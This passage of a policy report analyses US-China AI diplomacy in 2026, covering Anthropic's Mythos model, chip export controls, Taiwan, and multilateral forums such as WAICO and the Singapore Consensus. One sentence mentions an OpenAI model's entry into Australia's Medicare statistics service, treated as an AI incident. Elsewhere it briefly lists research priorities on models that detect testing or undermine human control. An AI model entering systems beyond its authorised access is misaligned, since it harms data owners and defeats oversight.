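Bessent reacted early. On 7 April he and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). He then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. By 6 May Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed talks, though Beijing had not yet chosen his counterpart,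 according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*.

Officials' statements, as well as these dates, link Mythos to the talks. Officials said that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted the discussions, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. White House officials also acknowledged that such systems made a channel with China essential, Laurie Chen reported. The officials gave this reason before the summit, so they were not explaining a success after the fact. But they were American and knew more about their own alarm than about Beijing's.

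Geopolitechs offers an explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos model made Washington want to talk to Beijing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought China's best systems might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. If government reviews delayed American models, China would catch up faster unless it delayed its own too. And if American companies restricted access to their most dangerous models while Chinese companies did not, criminals and terrorists could get equivalent ones from China.

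The evidence from Beijing is more mixed. At an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times report. In August The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese officials saw the model as a possible weapon against them and resented being unable to use it. These accounts show that Beijing both wanted and feared Mythos, but not that the model made Beijing want talks. A Chinese scholar had already called for talks at Davos in January.

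Mythos also made cooperation harder. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicted that the model would push American politics back towards strict chip controls, which Beijing would see as a breach of the trade truce. Neither government was well placed to ask the other for restraint. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), both were testing frontier models for their own cyber operations, and the US National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos.

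### AI accidents and the trade truce

The AI incidents that came to light in the autumn are a weaker case. American officials had wanted a channel since May, so the incidents cannot have given them the idea. They may help explain why Bessent's description of the channel had shifted by November towards incidents involving a country's own models. That description fits the OpenAI model's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service better than his earlier one did. But no American official is known to have cited that breach, or any other, as a reason for the change.

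The trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 also helped, because leaders who are already meeting about tariffs can add AI to the agenda with little political risk. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu (2026) describes the new trade boards as a "repeatable bargaining table", more valuable than any single purchase of aircraft or soybeans.

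The truce had been in place for about six months before Washington showed any interest in AI talks, so it was not enough on its own. Mythos might not have been enough either without Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. Both conditions were present in May 2026, so their separate contributions cannot be determined. Biden and Xi arranged the Geneva talks without a comparable shock from a new model.

The truce has also kept some spying cases from disrupting the talks. In December 2025 the administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials worried that sanctions would damage the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. After the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi and added, "what they do, we do too".

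### Taiwan and the nuclear talks of 2024

The clearest recent case of issue linkage between the two countries concerns nuclear weapons. On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The two governments did not announce another round.

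Meanwhile, Washington kept approving military sales and aid to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists what it approved after the November meeting:

- military electronics and support worth $300 million in December and $75 million in February;
- $2 billion in military financing, which Congress passed in April;
- $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters on 5 June;
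- $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, on 18 June.

By mid-July American officials were telling reporters that China had declined a follow-up meeting, according to *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian confirmed this on 17 July. He said that the arms sales had damaged the political atmosphere, that China would therefore "hold off" on discussing a new round of talks, and that the United States was fully responsible. He added that China would keep communicating about arms control if Washington respected its "core interests". US State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller replied that linking arms control to the arms sales undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely.

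Lin's statement is direct evidence that Beijing linked the subjects, but it does not prove that Taiwan was the main reason it left the talks. Beijing seems not to have responded to the American ideas for months before the June sales. It also had less to gain from arms control. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The arms sales may have given Beijing a public reason to leave talks it did not much want.

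The suspension did not extend to AI. Six weeks later, Wang Yi and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of AI talks. If Sullivan is right about how long the Lima sentence took to negotiate, Beijing was also willing to keep working with Washington on that sentence about nuclear weapons while the arms control talks were suspended.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, 28 months after Lin's announcement. AP called the agreements modest, but the three countries now plan to discuss how to reduce those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

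Taiwan could still interrupt the AI talks. Xi told Trump in May that it was the most important issue between their countries, and he raised it again in Shenzhen. In September, a White House review was still holding up more than $14 billion in arms for Taiwan. Releasing the arms would be a larger provocation than the sales Lin complained about in 2024.

### Chip controls and copied models

Beijing has reacted differently to disputes over technology, as the table shows.

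| Date | What Americans did | How Beijing responded | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Suspended cooperation in several areas | Climate and maritime talks stopped |
| July 2024 | Approved more arms for Taiwan | Blamed the sales | Nuclear arms control talks stopped |
| December 2024 | Widened chip controls | Banned exports of some critical minerals to the US | No known effect on AI talks, which had already lapsed |
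| June 2026 | Moved to close "loopholes" in chip controls | Protested | Planning for AI talks continued |
| September 2026 | Accused six Chinese firms of copying AI models | Called the accusation groundless | Beijing accepted the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of advanced chips | Protested and threatened countermeasures | The leaders still discussed AI |

In these cases Beijing suspended talks because of disputes over Taiwan but not because of disputes over technology. The cases are too few to establish a rule, but Beijing does have a better way to retaliate against chip controls than suspending talks. China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used to make chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Withholding gallium hurts American manufacturers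 directly, while suspending AI talks would hurt only an administration that badly wanted them.

In June, less than three weeks after the Beijing summit, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson complained of repeated American abuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The ministry asked Washington to correct its practices but did not mention the AI dialogue. By late July the two governments were reportedly planning that dialogue.

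Accusations of copying are closer to the subject of the talks. The White House memo of April 2026 warned that people who distil American models deliberately remove the models' security protections. If so, copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy could give users help that the original would refuse.

Beijing sees American restrictions as the larger problem. Laurie Chen reported that in May the Communist Party's flagship journal called Western AI measures a "systematic ecosystem blockade". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Chen that common ground is hard to find when one side wants to contain AI as a proliferation risk and the other sees containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology.

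Washington proposed the incident channel despite the accusations. They are more likely to cause trouble later, if American specialists have to explain their test methods to people from a firm on that list.

### November 2026 as a test

Several of these pressures coincided in November 2026. Republicans lost control of Congress early in the month, and Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that Nvidia supplies. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that US intelligence believes the executive was spying for China. PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes this.

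Four days later, the Commerce Department filed its new rule on chips. Earlier controls dealt mainly with physical shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent one in another country. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H200 chips.

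Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The potential effect is large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

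The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while he led the AI talks. The bureau is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, and it may have credited other agencies so prominently because of a dispute inside the administration. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Lutnick wanted a softer approach, while Rubio, Greer and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader limits.

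On 17 November, China's Foreign Ministry called the restrictions economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

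The next day, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Michelle Ng reported that he had not done that for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two leaders discussed AI on 19 November, and Bessent said afterward that the spying allegations had not come up. On 24 November, a few days before the deadline, China announced that it would extend its suspension of the minerals ban.

### Why Beijing kept talking

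Xi and Trump did not discuss chip controls in May. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China needing American chips less than it used to. CSIS noted that month that no H200 chips had reportedly reached China because Beijing restricted purchases, even though Washington had licensed some buyers.

This fits the H200 better than it fits the November rule. Beijing can discourage purchases of American chips to help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers while still wanting Chinese developers to rent better ones abroad. Laurie Chen reported in May that shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration use. China may have had little need for the chips Washington was willing to sell, but it still wanted the computing power that Washington restricted in November.

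Beijing may also have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The 90-day licensing period gives both sides time to bargain. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could escalate again if the next restrictions went further. Washington wanted a similar separation of issues in 2024, but Beijing rejected it over Taiwan.

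Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the new limits on divisions inside the administration, so they have good reason to stay close to Trump. Trump's successful campaign to get Nvidia to reinstate Huang, who favours selling chips to China, probably encouraged them. But Huang returned only after the Shenzhen meeting, so his reinstatement cannot explain Xi's behaviour there.

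These explanations concern the relationship as a whole. They help explain why Xi welcomed Trump, but they are weak evidence of how much either leader values AI safety. Once Xi had decided to go ahead with the meeting, he gave up almost nothing by also discussing AI in general terms.

A meeting between officials would have been a harder test. The November exchange is not known to have taken place, and Beijing may have let it lapse as a quiet protest against the chip rule. The dates allow for that, but no reporting connects the exchange to the rule.

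### Domestic politics

Before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal AI governance talks with China, because they saw AI as a race with one winner. The talks went ahead anyway. A president can open a dialogue without a vote in Congress, so broad opposition need not prevent one.

Congress has more influence over events surrounding the talks. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in May, would sharply limit China's access to semiconductor supply chains. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, a research firm, told Laurie Chen that the summit was a crucial chance for Beijing to get Washington to stop the bill. In November, some supporters of a tougher China policy worried that Trump would trade away the new chip limits while in Shenzhen, but there is no sign that he did.

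Liu argues that before the midterm elections, Trump wanted visible results from China. After the vote, however, the Republican defeat and the reports about Huang strengthened calls for tighter measures, according to The Straits Times. Morrison Foerster cites predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background to the chip rule.

The election may not have caused the rule. The officially announced reason was to stop companies from evading existing controls, and Morrison Foerster notes that industry had expected some of the changes. The election and the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content. Because Republicans did badly in agricultural states, Trump also has a new reason to ask Xi for farm purchases, so soybeans will compete with AI for the leaders' attention in Miami.

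A Communist Party congress in 2027 is expected to give Xi a fourth term, which gives him a reason to keep relations with Washington calm. The Straits Times reports that purges are still reaching the top of the party, which gives him another. But an American action that made him look weak shortly before the congress could set back the talks.

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. They worry that Congress or a later administration could undo an agreement and then use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. The American election result gave any official who shared that worry a reason to promise less.

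A tariff dispute may be the next test for the AI dialogue. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs just before the truce expires on 10 January. People familiar with the plans said total tariffs would stay within the levels the two countries had agreed. If they exceeded those levels, the dialogue could be more vulnerable than it was in November, because it is part of the trade consultations.

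## Why both states also join multilateral AI talks

While tariff and chip issues hold up their bilateral talks, the two governments continue to address AI alongside dozens of other countries, as they have since 2023 at summits, in United Nations votes and through scientific groups. Some of these forums cover the same risks as the bilateral talks, including loss of control and AI in nuclear command.

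### What a larger forum offers and costs

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. In December 2025, the Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems with 118 votes, none of them from the nine nuclear-armed states. The resolution is not binding, but RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* suggests that nuclear-armed states opposed it because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. A government that can gather votes can therefore put some pressure on a rival that would ignore it in a private meeting.

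Influence over standards has more commercial value. Most countries do not build frontier models and will probably adopt other countries' tests and rules for these models. If twenty governments adopted a Chinese standard for testing AI in hospitals, Chinese suppliers would already meet it, while American suppliers might have to change their products.

Both powers therefore have a reason to court developing countries, and China has worked hard at it. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

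Talks have more drawbacks when more governments take part. A US official who might tell one Chinese counterpart about a failed safety test would not tell the 84 other delegations at a summit on military AI. Large forums are also slow. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold an exchange of views on military AI, and governments met for it in Geneva the following June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

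Wording also becomes vaguer in multilateral talks, because more governments have to accept it. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first such summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But in it, governments resolve to understand the risks and "as appropriate act", and to collaborate "as appropriate" on their policies. A government could do nothing for years without clearly breaking either promise.

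### How the two governments acted

| Forum | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly, March 2024 | US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| UN General Assembly, July 2024 | Chinese resolution on access to AI | Supported | Sponsored |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Responsible military use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
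| Paris summit, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Voted against | Abstained |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in the military domain | Voted against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Responsible military use | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
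| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | Independent scientific panel on AI | Voted against | Did not vote against |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Broad principles for AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN dialogue on AI governance, July 2026 | Global governance of AI | Argued against heavy regulation | Promoted its open models |

The official record is strongest for Bletchley, A Coruña and the December 2025 votes. Most of the other entries rely on news reports. The United Nations reports a 167 to 5 vote on military AI in 2025 and names every country that opposed or abstained. China is not among them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

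The two military summits belong to a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the first summit's text. A Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), which compares the three summits in more detail, says China endorsed the first.

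The number of countries supporting the A Coruña text has grown from 35 at the close of the summit to 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

### Whether signing tracks commitment

Signatures are a poor measure of commitment. The Biden administration supported every text in the table that came up during its term, but it made no more progress with China than the Trump administration did. It got one official meeting on AI and one sentence on nuclear weapons. Trump's administration rejected five of the next six texts but went on to propose the incident channel. China's record of signing barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while its talks with Washington stopped and started again.

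American choices varied even within one month, so the change of president does not fully explain them. In early February 2026 the administration declined to endorse the A Coruña text. On 12 February it voted against the UN's scientific panel, joined only by Paraguay, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Nine days later the New Delhi summit published its declaration with American and Chinese support.

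The texts set different expectations for governments. The A Coruña document set out 20 principles for military AI, including clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. The UN panel gave an international body a continuing role. The New Delhi Declaration did neither. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls it non-binding, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists respect for national sovereignty among its themes. It eventually had 91 endorsers, and a signature on a text that nearly everyone is willing to sign reveals very little about any one government.

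China also prefers general wording, at least on military AI. Li Chijiang, who led its delegation in A Coruña, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. China then declined to endorse a document affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. Jin argued that the declaration's principles were vague, that they could lock in the advantage of countries already ahead, and that China needed room to develop its own systems. He also thought both powers doubted that anyone could verify compliance. He may be right about verification, but vagueness is a weak explanation, because China endorsed the even vaguer New Delhi text two weeks later.

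The nuclear votes are harder to interpret. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the nuclear command, control and communications systems themselves, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so. The United States voted against this, and China abstained.

The UN text covered more than the Lima sentence, so this was not simply a retreat from Lima. An early-warning system that uses AI to identify missiles is part of nuclear command. The Lima sentence allows software to judge the radar data with hardly any human checking, but that would be hard to reconcile with the UN text. Washington, London and Paris said they could not support the resolution because it left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems. RSIS found China's reasoning similar.

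Refusing a multilateral text did not always stop China from accepting a bilateral one. In September 2024, it stayed out of the Seoul document, which called for human control over nuclear decisions. Two months later in Lima, Xi endorsed that principle with Biden. China may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the Seoul text.

### Refusals that had little to do with safety

The United States did not sign the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. Their reasons were nearly opposite, so a list of signatories would be a poor guide to the two governments' views on safety.

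Some American votes were part of a wider break with the UN. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but warned in 2025 that a similar text could lead to "a global governance regime". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a civil society account of the 2025 disarmament debates, found that the new American position affected voting results more generally. A US official who opposed UN authority over any subject would have voted against the AI texts no matter how useful their safety provisions were.

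Who writes a resolution also matters. In November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The EU has some of the world's strictest AI laws, so hostility to regulation cannot explain its position. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presents the vote as a defeat for the West.

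A vote in these forums is therefore better evidence of how a government sees international institutions than of how seriously it takes AI risks. The American votes since 2025 fit a consistent policy of avoiding giving any global body authority over AI. That policy still allows an arrangement with Beijing alone.

### China's new organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered a forum where all countries would have a say, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The plans included training, joint research and sharing open-source models.

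A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. More countries signed on 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it.

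The signing began a week of AI diplomacy. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations then attended the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). They produced one action plan on cooperation and development and another on ethics.

Setting up WAICO takes much more commitment than giving a speech. Beijing has negotiated a treaty, passed it through its legislature and agreed to host a headquarters. But these steps show that China wants a leading role in AI governance, which it might want just as much if it were insincere about cooperating on safety. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries. Its stated aims mention safety, but China has not announced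 any WAICO work on testing frontier models or reporting accidents.

Asia Times reports that the Chinese commentators who thought fear had driven Washington to the talks pointed particularly to the AI partnerships Beijing formed with 28 countries in Shanghai. The dates don't support this explanation, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue two months before the signing.

Not all WAICO members have sided with China. Pakistan and Georgia signed the WAICO agreement but also endorsed the A Coruña text, which China declined. For countries like these, joining a Chinese organisation seems to be a way to get training and technology without giving up other forums.

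### American exports instead of global rules

Washington competes for the same countries mainly by selling them technology. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. A country that bought one would probably adopt American security practices along with the equipment, without any international body having to approve them. This resembles the American template that Bessent described in May 2026.

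TNW, citing Reuters, reports that at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Each government recommended what suited its own companies. American firms earn more from closed models and do better with few rules. Chinese firms that give models away gain users in countries that cannot afford American prices.

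American export controls make Washington's offer less attractive. The November chip rule covers some shipments to Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO. Its exception for American-owned companies may steer those countries toward American data centres, but their governments may also conclude from the rule that they need a second supplier.

Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules at the APEC summit in November. He may prefer to deal with Xi alone because the United States can leave a bilateral dialogue more easily than it can change a rule that 100 other countries have adopted.

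### Scientific routes

Scientists can often agree on what is dangerous before their governments agree on what to do about it. According to a letter published by the UK Parliament, the Bletchley summit commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, to write a report on the state of the science that would help build a shared understanding of frontier risks. It became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The report does not recommend policies, so a government can use its findings without accepting anyone's rules.

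The Singapore Consensus, a companion effort, sets research priorities. Singapore convened experts in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab. Few official meetings could assemble such a group, and company researchers know far more about frontier models than most diplomats do.

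Bengio and colleagues argue that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest" because countries can share it at little competitive cost. Their priorities overlap with the subjects American experts have proposed for the bilateral talks:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- clear limits on a model's ability to undermine human control;
- safeguards for models that anyone can download and alter;
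- shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

Downloadable models are a particularly good subject for the two governments to discuss. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so American researchers can study the problem without asking the Chinese government for secrets. Chinese developers also have an interest in safeguards that still work after users modify a model, because the US government might otherwise treat every open release as a threat.

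Governments have made little use of this work relative to the effort researchers have put into it. Singapore's media and technology regulator helped run the project, and contributors came from official AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, represented China, along with Xue Lan, who advises the government. No US government agency is on the list of contributors.

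Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have cited the Consensus in connection with the incident channel. The recommendation on cyber incidents appeared two months before Bessent proposed the channel in New York, but his colleagues had been discussing a line of communication since May. The Consensus is more likely to have influence through people who worked on it, such as Karson Elmgren, who helped design a detailed version of the channel, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. They can test an idea in Singapore and then explain it to officials at home.

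Other scientific projects are closer to one government's position. The 2025 World Internet Conference report had co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, but it called for a global framework centred on the UN and criticised export controls, much as Chinese diplomats do. In 2024, the United States promoted an international network of AI safety institutes to test models jointly, and China is not a member.

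The UN's scientific panel was supposed to avoid this problem. Guterres said its 40 members would give every country independent advice and let them discuss AI "on an equal footing", according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Because the US opposed the panel, Washington may dismiss its findings even when Chinese officials accept them. The two governments would then need a different source of evidence when they met about a disputed test.

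### How the forums affect the bilateral talks

The larger forums probably helped prepare the first bilateral round. At Bletchley, American and Chinese officials endorsed the same description of misuse and loss of control, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. China then co-sponsored the American resolution on AI at the UN in March 2024, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May. Because the governments were cooperating in multilateral and bilateral talks at the same time, a general willingness to cooperate could explain all of these steps. Even so, their negotiators had some shared wording to start from.

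There is little sign that multilateral talks prepared the two states for bilateral ones in 2026. The bilateral talks resumed three months after Washington had rejected two multilateral texts, and the September agreement did not build on New Delhi. Both governments also send different people to the two kinds of talks. Li Chijiang, China's delegate in A Coruña, works in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while China's trade team handles the AI talks with Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng will therefore benefit from what Chinese diplomats learn in a debate on military AI only if someone passes it on to him.

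So far, the two governments have competed for influence in other countries. China signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, and five days later Reuters reported that the two governments were planning their own AI talks. Each could criticise the other's model of governance in public and still send officials to discuss accidents. Competition would do more damage to these talks if Beijing insisted on handling incident reports through WAICO or the UN, but Beijing has accepted a direct channel.

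China takes part in both the multilateral forums and the bilateral talks. The Trump administration has left most global AI bodies to others and instead focused its limited interest in cooperation on a dialogue with Beijing. That dialogue therefore matters more than it did in 2024, when American officials could also raise concerns in forums that both governments supported.

A bilateral agreement can also spread to other governments. Two months after the Obama-Xi cyber agreement of 2015, the leaders of the Group of 20 endorsed its principle against stealing trade secrets online. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an AI incident, other governments could copy the definition and use it in their own warnings. The Group of 20 meets in Miami in December, but the two governments have not yet published a definition.
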